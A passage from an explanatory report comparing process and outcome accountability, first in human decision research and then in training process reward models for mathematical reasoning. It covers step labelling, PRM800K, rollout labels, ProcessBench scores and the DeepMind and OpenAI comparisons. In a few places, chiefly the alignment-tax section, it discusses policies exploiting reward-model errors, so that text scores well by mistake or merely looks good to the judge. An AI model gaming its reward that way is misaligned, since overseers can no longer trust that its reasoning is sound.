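| $C_2$ and $C_3$ | 4 | 7 |
| All three | 7 | 1 |

In the simple task, adding $C_1$ always raises a phone's popularity by 3 points. In the complex task, it adds 6 points to a phone with neither of the other features and takes 6 points away from a phone with both. A participant can do well in the simple task by working out what each feature is worth and adding the values. That fails in the complex task, where remembering how similar phones did works better.

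The process group predicted more accurately in the simple task, but there was no significant difference in the complex one. A second experiment, with 87 undergraduates, had the same pattern of results. In the simple task, the process group's typical error was 2.46 points on a scale from 0 to 10, against 2.73 for the outcome group. Process accountability helped participants who scored low on a test of analytical reasoning, while high scorers did equally well under either form. De Langhe's explanation is that process accountability encourages people to analyse features one by one, which strong reasoners do anyway, but does not improve judgement from remembered examples.

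Reviewers have sometimes overstated this result. Patil and colleagues report that outcome accountability improved performance on the complex task, but the experiments found no difference between process and outcome accountability on that task. The university's summary of De Langhe's thesis concludes that evaluating decision makers on their outcomes is justified because most business problems are complex and nonlinear. But equal performance doesn't favour either form of accountability, and the experiments didn't measure other effects that outcome accountability might have on a business.

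Most of these studies compared process accountability directly with outcome accountability, so it is also unclear whether the first improves judgement or the second harms it. Later experiments in Berlin and Basel compared people who had to justify some of their judgements with people who did not. The participants, 144 in one experiment and 110 in the other, learned to estimate the toxicity of imaginary bugs. Having to justify judgements neither helped in a simple additive task nor hurt in a complex one. This suggests that process accountability may have done better in the earlier studies because outcome accountability harmed judgement. However, the process group had to justify only 20 of 250 judgements, and everyone earned money for accuracy, so that group was partly accountable for outcomes too.

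### Box-ticking and known preferences

Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the literature in 1999 and found that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. Before forming an opinion, people must learn that they will have to explain themselves to an audience, and they must not know the audience's views. The audience should know the subject reasonably well, care about accuracy and about how people reached their judgement, and have a legitimate reason to ask. People who know what the audience thinks can just agree with it, and those who have already committed themselves tend to look for a defence. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that accountability almost always changes how people decide, but that most forms of it don't improve judgement.

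Those conditions make the early laboratory results a poor guide to offices. Patil and colleagues point out that participants in most process experiments didn't know which methods their evaluators would approve of, so they had to prepare a defence that would satisfy almost anyone. An employee usually does know, and the safest defence is to use the approved method, even if it is bad. The experimenters may also have treated the process group with more respect. Its members typically expected an interview about their thinking, while members of the outcome group often got only a score or a bonus. Some of the apparent benefit of process accountability could therefore come from participants feeling that somebody valued their opinion.

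This leads to problems in organizations. Managers who want to show that they hire fairly can complete all the required steps without changing whom they hire or promote, and analysts can appear to follow strict standards of evidence while still making errors in their estimates. Patil and colleagues call this "cosmetic compliance". Even people who follow a procedure sincerely may keep following it after conditions have changed, because it gives them an excuse for a bad result. Departments may also have different standards for a good decision. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of an advertising copy meeting, argues that having to justify decisions can push research staff towards numbers and creative staff towards personal judgement, because their own supervisors favour those styles. This can make it harder for the group to agree.

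Process accountability may also discourage people from using knowledge they can't put into words. An experienced buyer might know that a supplier is unreliable without being able to say why. De Langhe cites experiments in which people who analysed the reasons for their preferences agreed less with experts and were less satisfied with their choices afterwards. DeCaro and colleagues found in 2011 that filming people made them worse at learning categories that required combining several features intuitively, but not categories with a simple rule. The Berlin experiment found no such harm from written justifications, so this effect is plausible but not well established.

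### Ten months of forecasting

Outcome accountability has little time to work in a short experiment. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to be held accountable for using good methods (process), for accuracy (outcome), for both (hybrid) or for neither (control). The outcome group forecast more accurately than the process group, and the gap grew over time. However, the process group shared knowledge in a way that helped other people more. The hybrid group was more accurate than the process group and better at sharing knowledge than the outcome group.

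This is probably the best evidence for outcome accountability, and it fits the arithmetic of the 20 bets. Luck partly cancels out when a forecaster answers many questions, and over ten months she has time to change a method that isn't working. A fixed set of good practices is also less useful when the situation keeps changing. But the result doesn't extend to every uncertain task. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, found that accountability generally did not improve performance on highly random or politically charged tasks and sometimes made it worse.

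### What an employer can observe

In 1979 Ouchi distinguished two ways of controlling work and argued that the choice between them depends on what managers know. Behaviour control means checking that people do the job in the right way, and output control means measuring what they produce. Behaviour control requires managers to know which actions lead to good results. On a canning line they usually do, and they can watch whether workers follow the instructions. Output control requires a good measure of results. Nobody can write complete instructions for running a fashion shop, but the owner can easily count sales. Managers who have both can use either form of control. When they have neither, as often happens in a research laboratory, Ouchi expected organizations to rely on choosing people who share their aims and on strengthening those aims, which he called clan control.

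In 1985, Eisenhardt combined this with agency theory, the part of economics that deals with hiring someone whose effort the employer can't fully observe. An employer can pay for better information about behaviour or tie pay to results. Tying pay to results transfers risk to the employee. A salesperson on commission earns less in a recession however hard he works, so he may want higher average pay in return. A salary avoids this risk, but the employer needs another way to know whether he is working. Paying for results therefore makes most sense when results are easy to measure and depend mainly on what the employee does.

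In practice, people also choose according to whom they trust. Patil and colleagues describe research in which American managers favoured outcome accountability for groups they suspected of taking advantage when nobody was looking. Conservatives tended to want it for public school teachers, and liberals for companies implementing equal opportunity rules. When liberals learned that teachers had responded by manipulating test scores, they mostly blamed the system and wanted to move towards process accountability. Conservatives saw the cheating as a reason for stricter outcome accountability. The two sides swapped positions when the cheats were corporate personnel managers, so their reactions are better evidence of their politics than of which system works.

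Some organizations hold people to account for both process and outcome. An investment firm, for example, may limit the risks its staff can take and reward them for returns within those limits. Patil and colleagues warn that this combination can also fail if people faced with conflicting demands concentrate on one and neglect the other.

Process accountability worked best when the task suited careful analysis and people couldn't simply guess what their judge wanted to hear. Outcome accountability worked best when people received many reliable results, had time to learn from them, and had no fixed procedure that was clearly good enough. Feedback in model training carries similar risks, since judging single results can reward luck and judging methods can reward whatever looks good to the judge. But an employee keeps her own motives and adapts to the incentives, while training changes the model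 itself.

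## How process reward models are built and trained

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training run produced over five million attempts, too many for any company to pay people to mark every step. To reward steps at that scale, developers get labels for a limited number of steps and train a PRM to predict the labels that new steps would get. The meaning of a high score depends on how developers divide a solution into steps, who or what labels the steps, how they train the PRM on the labels, and how they combine the step scores into one score for the whole solution.

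### Cutting a solution into steps

Most developers split solutions into steps at line breaks. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, OpenAI first trained its model to write one step per line. The researchers prompted the model with a few examples in that format, kept the solutions that reached the right answer, and trained the model on them for one pass. This training was meant to teach the model only the format.

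Lines are convenient units to label, but they don't always divide the reasoning sensibly. One problem in OpenAI's labelling interface asks for the numerator of a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. The step naming the numerator $x$ and the later line $5x = 6x - 14$ each get their own label. If a model wrote the whole derivation on one line, a label of "wrong" would not show where the mistake was. If it put every operation on a separate line, labellers would spend most of their time approving trivial steps.

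### Labels from people

Uesato and colleagues had a small annotation budget, so they spent it on difficult problems, where the most common answer among their model's attempts was wrong. They asked annotators to find the first major mistake in three attempts at each problem. Some solutions went to more than one annotator, and the researchers discarded the work of annotators who often disagreed with the others. This produced 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. That is little data for training a large model, so they started the PRM from the weights of their ORM, which had already learned to score solutions.

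PRM800K, the dataset that OpenAI collected, is about 80 times larger. It has roughly 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a much harder collection than GSM8K. Labellers saw the right final answer but no reference solution, because OpenAI didn't want them to favour one route to it. They had three labels to choose from:

- **Neutral:** the step is correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify.
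- **Positive:** the step meets the same conditions and also makes progress towards the solution.
- **Negative:** anything else.

At first, labellers judged several possible next steps at each point and could write their own if all of them were bad. This was slow, and solutions sometimes got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that made little progress. After about 40,000 labels, the researchers switched to showing labellers complete solutions and became more selective about which ones to show.

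To build PRM800K, the researchers looked for solutions that had a wrong final answer but were scored highly by the best PRM so far. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these solutions, so labelling the steps helps correct it more than labelling a solution with an obvious mistake would. The researchers collected ten batches this way and retrained the PRM between batches. Only about 14% of the labelled solutions in PRM800K are correct, but 73% of the labelled steps are, because a wrong solution usually begins with correct steps.

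To measure the benefit of this selection, they used their large PRM as a stand-in for human labellers and trained small PRMs on its labels. Choosing mostly convincing wrong answers was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing at random. Repeatedly retraining the model that chose the answers was unstable in this experiment and brought no improvement, so we don't know how much it helped in the real data collection.

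Labelers stopped at the first negative step in each solution. OpenAI wanted a fair comparison with outcome supervision, and labels beyond the first mistake would have given the PRM even more information than the ORM. Finding the first mistake also takes a person about as much effort as deciding whether the whole solution is correct. The drawback is that PRM800K contains very little data on the steps that follow a mistake.

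The quality of the labels is hard to judge. Before starting on the main collection, labellers had to agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. Most labellers presumably did better than this minimum, and OpenAI kept mixing in test questions and removed people whose work got worse. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, therefore read too much into the entry requirement when they infer from it that up to 25% of the final labels may be wrong.

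### Labels from continuations

Rollout labels like those of *Math-Shepherd* need no human labeller. A second model, the completer, writes $N$ continuations from a given step, eight in this case. If $k$ of them reach the known answer, the step's two possible labels are

$$y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{k}{N}, \qquad y_{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } k \ge 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = 0 \end{cases}$$

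If six of the eight continuations reach the answer, the soft label is 0.75 and the hard label is 1. If only one does, the soft label falls to 0.125 but the hard label is still 1. The researchers trained on hard labels because these fitted a standard language-model setup. They labelled about 440,000 solutions. If each solution had six steps, with eight continuations per step, this would take about 21 million continuations. The method therefore saves human time but uses a lot of computing.

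A wrong step can get a good label if the completer recovers from it. Suppose a $40 shirt is 25% off and delivery costs $5, so the correct total is $35. A solution's first step calculates the discount as $8 instead of $10. In five of the eight continuations, the completer uses the $8 discount and gets $37. In the other three, it recalculates the discount and gets $35. The wrong step receives a soft label of 0.375 and a hard label of 1, the same hard label a correct step would get.

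A weak completer causes the opposite mistake. If a step is right but the completer has only a 10% chance of solving the problem from there, the probability that all eight continuations fail and the step gets a hard label of 0 is $0.9^8$, or about 43%. A stronger completer would make this rarer, but it would also recover from wrong steps more often, so more of those would get a label of 1.

OmegaPRM, a 2024 method, reduces the number of continuations. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Feedback-based Multi-step Reasoning for Large Language Models on Mathematics*, describe it as a tree search that finds the first error by repeatedly halving the solution. Suppose a 16-step solution has a wrong answer. The program samples continuations after step 8. If some reach the right answer, it searches steps 9 to 16 for the error, and otherwise it searches steps 1 to 8. Four such checks locate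 the error, while testing each step in order could take 15. The branches of the tree are alternative next steps, and the program uses the tree to choose which partial solutions to extend. Halving works only if the completer succeeds before the first error and fails after it. If the error is in the first eight steps but a continuation from step 8 happens to reach the right answer, the program searches the wrong half.

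In 2025 Zhang and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, found that labels from rollouts were not good enough. They added a language model to judge each step and kept only the cases where the judge and the rollouts agreed. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* reports scores for several PRMs on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution. A perfect score is 100. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 28.9 after training on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels and 56.5 after training on PRM800K. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM, trained using both rollouts and a judge, averaged 78.3.

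These numbers don't isolate the effect of the labels, because the largest PRM is about ten times the size of the other two and *Math-Shepherd*'s solutions came from much weaker models than OpenAI's. The two smaller PRMs scored close together on grade-school problems (62.5 and 68.2) but far apart on the hardest olympiad problems (7.7 and 44.3). Rollout labels on easy problems may be good enough to train a PRM to find errors in easy problems.

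Pisano and Navigli avoid sampling by using planning puzzles, where a program can work out the consequences of every move. A move earns 0 if the rules forbid it, 0.25 if it makes the goal unreachable, 0.5 if the best plan afterwards has to return to an earlier position, 0.75 if it is valid but not part of any best plan, and 1 if it is part of one. In Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes to marked squares, pushing a box into the wrong corner would earn 0.25 because the player can't pull it out again. The method produced nearly a million labelled steps from 14,714 problems. Apart from the check for illegal moves, these labels still depend on where a step leads, but a planner determines that exactly instead of estimating it from eight samples. Pisano and Navigli report that adding this data to PRM800K and *Math-Shepherd* improved the resulting PRMs in mathematics, and improved them even more outside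 it. Most reasoning has no such planner, so the gain depends on whether what PRMs learn from puzzles transfers to other problems.

### What the model learns to predict

A PRM is usually an ordinary language model with a small change to its output, so that a single pass over a solution gives the probability that each step is correct.

The simplest training objective treats each step as a separate classification. If $y_t$ is the label of step $t$ and $q_t$ is the PRM's probability that the step is correct, training minimizes

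$$L = -\sum_t \left[\, y_t \log q_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-q_t) \,\right]$$

A score of 0.95 adds about 0.05 to the loss if the step is right and about 3.0 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most. OpenAI trained its PRM to predict all three of its labels, but *Math-Shepherd* found little difference between using two classes and three.

Another objective asks where the first error is. If $r_t$ is the probability that step $t$ is correct given that everything before it was, the probability that the first error occurs at step $j$ is

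$$p(j) = (1-r_j)\prod_{t<j} r_t$$

If a solution has five steps with scores of 0.98, 0.95, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.97, the probability that the first error is at step 3 is 0.98 × 0.95 × (1 − 0.40), or 0.56. The probability of no error is the product of the five scores, 0.33. Training raises the probability of the position that the labeller marked. When labels stop at the first error, this is equivalent to minimizing the sum of the step-by-step losses, because both objectives add $-\log r_t$ for each correct step $t$ and $-\log(1-r_j)$ for the wrong step $j$, where $r$ is a step's score. The two objectives differ only when the data also labels later steps.

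It is also possible to train on the order of the steps. A method called PQM treats a step's score as the expected success of the solution from that point on. A good step should raise this and a bad one should lower it, so the steps of a solution have a ranking. Its loss, which Wei and colleagues identify as the Plackett–Luce loss, treats a ranking as a series of choices, taking the best item first and then the best of the rest. If three steps in their true order have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of that ranking is

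$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+e^1+e^0}\times\frac{e^1}{e^1+e^0} \approx 0.67\times 0.73 \approx 0.49$$

Training raises this probability. Adding 10 to every score would leave the probability unchanged, so this loss determines only the differences between scores and doesn't make the scores themselves probabilities.

Implicit rewards need no step labels. The developers train a language model on whole-solution labels and compare it with a frozen reference copy. The reward for step $s_t$ is

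$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi(s_t \mid \text{problem and earlier steps})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_t \mid \text{problem and earlier steps})}$$

where $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the two models give to the text of the step, and $\beta$ sets the scale. With $\beta = 1$, a step that the trained model finds twice as likely as the reference does earns 0.69, and one that it finds a third as likely earns −1.10. These rewards add up to a total for the solution, and training makes the total high for right solutions and low for wrong ones. It is a cheap method, and developers can keep updating such a model while they train a policy. However, only the total ever meets a label, so the share that each step gets may have little to do with whether the step is right. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, an implicit PRM averaged only 41.5 on ProcessBench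 after training on about 197,000 examples.

Objectives built around the first error have trouble with a model that corrects itself, as reasoning models often do. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, train a PRM to estimate two probabilities for each step. The break probability $\alpha_t$ is the chance that the step spoils sound reasoning, and the repair probability $\beta_t$ is the chance that it fixes an earlier error. If $p_t$ is the probability that the reasoning is sound after step $t$, then

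$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

Suppose the reasoning is sound with probability 0.90, and the next step has a break probability of 0.7 and a repair probability of 0.1. The score drops to 0.28. If the following step identifies the mistake, and has a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.8, the score rises to 0.84, whereas under the first-error rule the score could not recover.

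PRM800K has few examples of repaired mistakes, so Gan and colleagues combined a fifth of it with three times as many examples that had only whole-solution labels. When one of these solutions reaches the right answer after an apparent mistake, the PRM can learn that the mistake was repaired. Their PRM averaged 65.8 on ProcessBench, compared with 58.3 when trained on step labels alone and 56.2 on whole-solution labels alone. Setting the repair probability to zero lowered the score by only 1.3 points, so most of the gain on this test came from mixing the two kinds of label. However, ProcessBench scores models only on finding the first error, so recognizing a repair does little to raise the score.

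### Writing a critique before scoring

The PRMs described so far produce a number without explaining it. A generative PRM writes a critique of the solution and then gives its verdicts. For example, a solution to $0^{(5^{6431564})}$ uses the rule that any positive integer to the power 0 is 1, and gives 1 as the answer. A small Qwen model asked to check this wrote that the rule was valid but misapplied, because 0 is the base here, not the exponent. It marked that step and the next as wrong.

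Developers have usually trained generative PRMs on critiques from larger models. GenPRM and ThinkPRM both learned from critiques filtered using rollouts or human labels. TIPS, a method from *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, uses no step labels and rewards the model only when its overall verdict is correct. The reward applies to the whole response, including the critique and the step verdicts. With 3,200 labelled solutions, TIPS raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2.

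Most of the improvement seems to come from writing critiques. A related Qwen model without the reasoning training improved from 63.8 to 77.7 when it wrote critiques. When it gave only labels, it started at 47.5 and gained less than a point. Writing critiques takes about 1,800 tokens per judgement instead of 48.

The paper supports TIPS with a theorem showing that if a model can judge a solution accurately only after writing a critique, and the correctness of the steps mostly determines the result, then the critique must contain information about the steps. But the theorem can never guarantee more than one bit of information, because whether a solution is right is a yes-or-no question. A critique could supply that bit by revealing only that some step is wrong, whereas picking out one of eight equally likely steps takes three bits.

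In one such case from the experiments, an older Qwen model kept getting better at judging whole solutions, while its judgments of individual steps improved at first and then got worse. The researchers suspect that it had learned to guess that a solution was wrong without locating the mistake. They recommend starting from models that already check work step by step, so some of the skill has to come from earlier training.

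### Training without any labels

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, use neither step labels nor answer checks. They insert a plus sign after each step of a solution up to a proposed first error, and a minus sign after the error itself. They then give this text to a language model and read off how probable it finds each sign. If $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus after step $t$, the score for a first error at step $j$ is

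$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j}\log p_t^+$$

This has the same form as the first-error probability, but the numbers come from a general-purpose model that nobody has trained on step labels.

Scoring one solution at a time gave mediocre results. Gadetsky and colleagues improved them by putting several marked solutions into the same prompt, so that the earlier ones act as examples for the later ones. They then trained a PRM to propose error positions with a high joint score. The researchers had to add a correction because the marks were very predictable to the language model whenever the marked error was at the same step in every solution, regardless of where the real errors were.

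Their PRM averaged about 48 on ProcessBench, against 37 for the same language model scoring solutions separately. It took 5.5 hours to train, compared with 4.25 for a version that used human labels. Calling it "unsupervised" is slightly generous, because its training solutions came from PRM800K, where OpenAI had selected most of them by checking the final answer and by consulting a PRM trained on human labels. Training on unselected solutions would be a better test.

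### Turning step scores into one score

Developers need to combine the step scores to compare whole solutions, and the rule they choose can reverse the ranking. Suppose a short solution has the five scores from the earlier example (0.98, 0.95, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.97) and a long one has twenty steps that each score 0.94.

| Rule | Short solution | Long solution | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the scores | 0.33 | 0.29 | Short |
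| Lowest score | 0.40 | 0.94 | Long |
| Average score | 0.84 | 0.94 | Long |
| Last score | 0.97 | 0.94 | Short |

Multiplying the step scores is the right rule if each score is an accurate probability that the step is correct, given that the earlier steps were. Twenty steps with a 6% chance of error each are more likely than not to include a mistake. But if the PRM gives 0.94 to almost any decent step, multiplying just penalizes longer solutions. Using the lowest score avoids this problem but ignores how many doubtful steps there are. If the lowest score is 0.40, a solution with one such step gets the same score as a solution with six.

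Using the last score makes sense for a PRM like Uesato and colleagues', where each score covers all the steps so far, even though it ignores the doubtful third step in this example. An early mistake should lower every later score, so multiplying the scores would count it several times. With rollout labels, the last score estimates whether the finished solution is right, while the product of several chances of success has no obvious meaning.

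In practice, the choice of how to combine step scores has often mattered less than the table suggests. When OpenAI's PRM chose among 1,860 solutions to each problem and neutral steps counted as positive, the product led to a right answer 78.2% of the time and the lowest score 77.6%. When neutral steps counted as negative, the lowest score did slightly better, 77.8% against 77.4%. *Math-Shepherd* used the lowest score, and Gadetsky and colleagues found the last score marginally better than the product. *Let's Verify Step by Step* notes that the product has a slight bias against long solutions. This bias is probably a greater danger when solutions vary a lot in length, as they do for models that write thousands of tokens before answering.

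### Testing whether a PRM finds mistakes

ProcessBench contains solutions that various language models wrote to problems from four collections, ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. Each solution comes with the position of its first wrong step, or a note that it has none. A PRM has to name the position or pass the solution. Its score, called F1, combines its accuracy $a_w$ on solutions with a mistake and its accuracy $a_c$ on solutions without one:

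$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_w a_c}{a_w + a_c}$$

A PRM that accepts every solution is right about all the sound ones but scores zero. With accuracies of 60% and 80%, the score is about 69, slightly below their average. PRMBench, another test, covers finer distinctions, such as whether a PRM detects redundant steps as well as wrong ones.

These are average ProcessBench scores from the comparison in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026), plus Gadetsky and colleagues' result.

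| Model | What it learned the task from | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, prompted as a judge | No PRM training | 87.9 |
| TIPS, 4 billion parameters | Whole-solution labels | 85.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct, prompted as a judge | No PRM training | 79.4 |
| Claude-4.7-Opus, prompted as a judge | No PRM training | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Rollouts and a stronger model | 78.3 |
| GenPRM-32B | Rollouts and a stronger model | 77.6 |
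| ThinkPRM-14B | Human labels and a stronger model | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | Human labels | 56.5 |
| Gadetsky and colleagues' PRM | No labels | About 48 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on *Math-Shepherd* | Rollouts | 28.9 |

TIPS has the best score of any trained PRM in the comparison, but o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, scores higher without any training for the task. The two leading models both reason at length before giving a verdict, which fits the finding that critiques help. The models differ in size, age and training data, so we can't tell from the table which kind of label is best, but the results do show that a model can find wrong steps well without training on human step labels.

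A good ProcessBench score may not make a PRM more useful. When Gadetsky and colleagues had PRMs choose the best of eight answers from one Qwen model, a PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels and one trained on PRM800K both averaged 60.4%. All ten PRMs tested scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, although perfect selection would have reached 69.1%. To choose correctly, a PRM only has to score the right solution above the wrong ones, which it can do even if it misplaces the error in every wrong solution.

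## Tests of the two methods in mathematics

Uesato and colleagues made the first thorough comparison of process and outcome supervision in 2022, using a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model and the grade-school problems of GSM8K. They found little difference in how often the final answer was right. A year later, OpenAI compared the two methods using a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels, and found that process supervision was clearly better. The results seem to conflict largely because the two studies measured different things.

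### Grade-school problems

The most process-based model in the DeepMind study learned to imitate human-written solutions to about 7,100 training problems. The most outcome-based model had five worked examples in its prompt and no other human reasoning. It trained for up to five rounds on its own solutions that reached the right answer. In the test, each model generated 96 solutions to each of 1,319 new problems, and its answer was chosen by majority voting, which takes the most common final answer.

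Final-answer error was 22.3% for imitation and 23.5% for outcome training, a difference of about 16 problems. Trace error differed more, at 11.4% for imitation and 19.8% for outcome training. Outcome training needed much less human-written text, since a final answer is one to four tokens long and a written solution takes hundreds.

The trace figures are rough because raters often disagreed about whether a solution contained a mistake. If a mistake counts only when both raters marked it, the rates are 4.8% for imitation and 7.9% for outcome training. If one rater is enough, they are 18.0% and 31.7%. The outcome-trained model does worse either way, but the difference is only about 6 solutions in 200 when both raters must agree.

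The two models differed in more than their reward, since only one had been trained on thousands of human solutions. When the researchers started with imitation and then trained on final answers, trace error was 12.1%, close to the figure for imitation alone. Much of the 19.8% trace error may therefore come from training on few good solutions rather than from the outcome reward itself.

### An outcome model that checks steps

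Reward models lowered both error rates. At test time, each solution's vote was weighted by its reward-model score. Some models had also been trained against a reward model.

| Training | Choice of answer | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
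| Imitation | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Against an ORM, no imitation | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Imitation, then against an ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Imitation, then against a PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

Although the ORM learned only from final answers, using it to choose among the imitation model's solutions cut trace error surprisingly far, from 11.4% to 4.4%. Its predictions matched the human step labels on 85% of steps, but matched outcome labels, the kind used to train it, on only 77%.

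Suppose the first three steps of a solution are right and the fourth is wrong. The outcome label marks every step as "incorrect", but nothing in the early steps indicates the later mistake, so an ORM will tend to score them as correct. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step was easier for the ORM than working out the answer itself. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics.

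Later work partly supports the finding. The verifier in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* also learned to find wrong steps from whole-solution labels, but it wrote critiques. AutoPSV, which learns step scores from the same kind of label without writing critiques, averaged only 45.3 on ProcessBench after training on about 197,000 examples. The theory in *Inducing Process Supervision* predicts that the effect should fade when a model can tell immediately whether a final answer is right, because it then doesn't need to check the steps. DeepMind's ORM may have learned to check steps partly because it wasn't good enough at the problems to judge answers without doing so.

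Training against the ORM after imitation gave the lowest trace error, 3.4%, compared with 3.8% for the PRM, a difference of less than one solution in 200. Without imitation, training against an ORM still reduced trace error to 5.5%. Final-answer labels were therefore enough to remove most of the bad reasoning, provided a reward model converted them into something like step feedback.

The PRM in this comparison started from the ORM's weights, so it was not a pure case of process supervision. The researchers also chose the best of five training rounds by error on the test problems, which probably makes all the reinforcement learning results look slightly better than they should.

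The study found that checking steps helped identify questions a model was likely to get wrong. When the imitation model declined to answer the 30% of questions where the PRM's confidence was lowest, its error on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. Declining half the questions lowered it to 1.5%. Declining 30% cut the error of the imitation models about fivefold but that of the outcome-trained model only threefold, perhaps because a reward model can judge an answer more reliably when the steps leading to it make sense. On pre-algebra problems from another collection, however, every model got 60% to 70% wrong, and neither kind of supervision had a clear advantage.

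### Harder problems and more labels

OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* compared only reward models. A single model, fine-tuned from the base version of GPT-4, wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems from MATH. The researchers took the solution that each reward model scored highest and checked its final answer. The PRM's choice was right on 78.2% of the problems and the ORM's on 72.4%, while majority voting reached 69.6%. The PRM was ahead for every number of solutions, and its lead grew as the number rose. A larger pool contains more wrong solutions that look convincing, so a reward model that is more likely to score them highly gains less from it.

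The PRM's 5.8-point lead doesn't isolate the effect of step labels, because the two reward models trained on different solutions. The PRM trained on PRM800K, a better-chosen set made up mostly of convincing wrong answers. The ORM trained on about ten times as much data, with 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem. OpenAI thought training the ORM on PRM800K alone would be a mistake because so few of the solutions in it are correct, and adding random solutions to balance the set didn't improve the ORM.

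A smaller experiment removed this difference. The researchers used models pretrained with about 200 times less computing power, and the large PRM labelled their solutions in place of people. Three series of reward models trained on identical solutions, between 1 and 200 per problem. The only difference was the labels:

- the large PRM's verdict on each step,
- the large PRM's verdict on the whole solution,
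- a check of the final answer.

Each reward model then chose among 500 solutions per problem. The models with step labels did best at every amount of data.

This separates two advantages of process supervision. The first is catching right answers reached by bad reasoning, which made the large PRM's whole-solution labels better than answer checks. The further gain from step labels must come from locating the mistake. OpenAI considers the whole-solution labels the fairer baseline, because MATH arguably exaggerates the problem of right answers from wrong reasoning, but leaves readers to decide.

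The experiment is well controlled, but its labels came from the large PRM, so it doesn't measure how much human error would matter. A person who labels 20 steps has more chances to make a mistake than one who checks a single answer.

OpenAI also tested the large reward models on recent AP exams, which American high-school students take, and on recent exams from the AMC, a mathematics competition. Each question had 100 solutions.

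| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The PRM did best on all four tests. The ORM did worse than simple voting on every AP exam and beat voting overall only because of its AMC score. The tests are small (one AP Calculus question is worth 2.2 points), but the results suggest that an ORM can learn something about the training problems that doesn't apply to new ones.

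*Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning* (2026) found a more extreme case in a diffusion language model, which refines a whole text over several passes instead of writing it token by token. Given 32 solutions to each MATH problem, an ORM trained on GSM8K picked a correct one for about 7% of the problems, roughly the same as picking at random. Majority voting reached 17.2%, and 54.1% of the problems had at least one correct solution. An ORM trained on MATH did work on MATH, and it beat PRM-guided generation by 9.85 points. That comparison also depends on how the PRM's scores steered the generation, so it doesn't show that ORMs score solutions more accurately.

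### The claim of a negative alignment tax

OpenAI cites these results to claim that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performs better. In its announcement, OpenAI describes a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning" and says the method directly trains a model to produce reasoning that humans endorse.

The researchers trained reward models on step labels but deliberately did not use them to train the model that wrote the solutions. The results show that a PRM can be better than an ORM at choosing among finished solutions, but they don't show that training on steps has no downside.

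The difference matters because training is more likely than selection to exploit a reward model's errors. The 1,860 solutions came from a model that had not been trained on the PRM's scores. During reinforcement learning, each update makes highly scored text more likely, including text that scored well by mistake. A reward model that is good at selecting solutions could therefore still fail when used for training. OpenAI's comparison also leaves out the cost of 800,000 human labels, while a program can check final answers almost for free.

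Measuring the tax on training requires training the same model once on steps and once on results, then comparing the two. The closest comparison from that period is in the DeepMind study. These are the final-answer errors of the imitation model after further training, without a reward model to help choose the answer.

| Further training | Majority vote | Single most likely solution |
|---|---|---|
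| None | 22.3% | 41.1% |
| On final answers | 20.2% | 35.0% |
| Against an ORM | 17.8% | 31.2% |
| Against a PRM | 17.6% | 34.4% |

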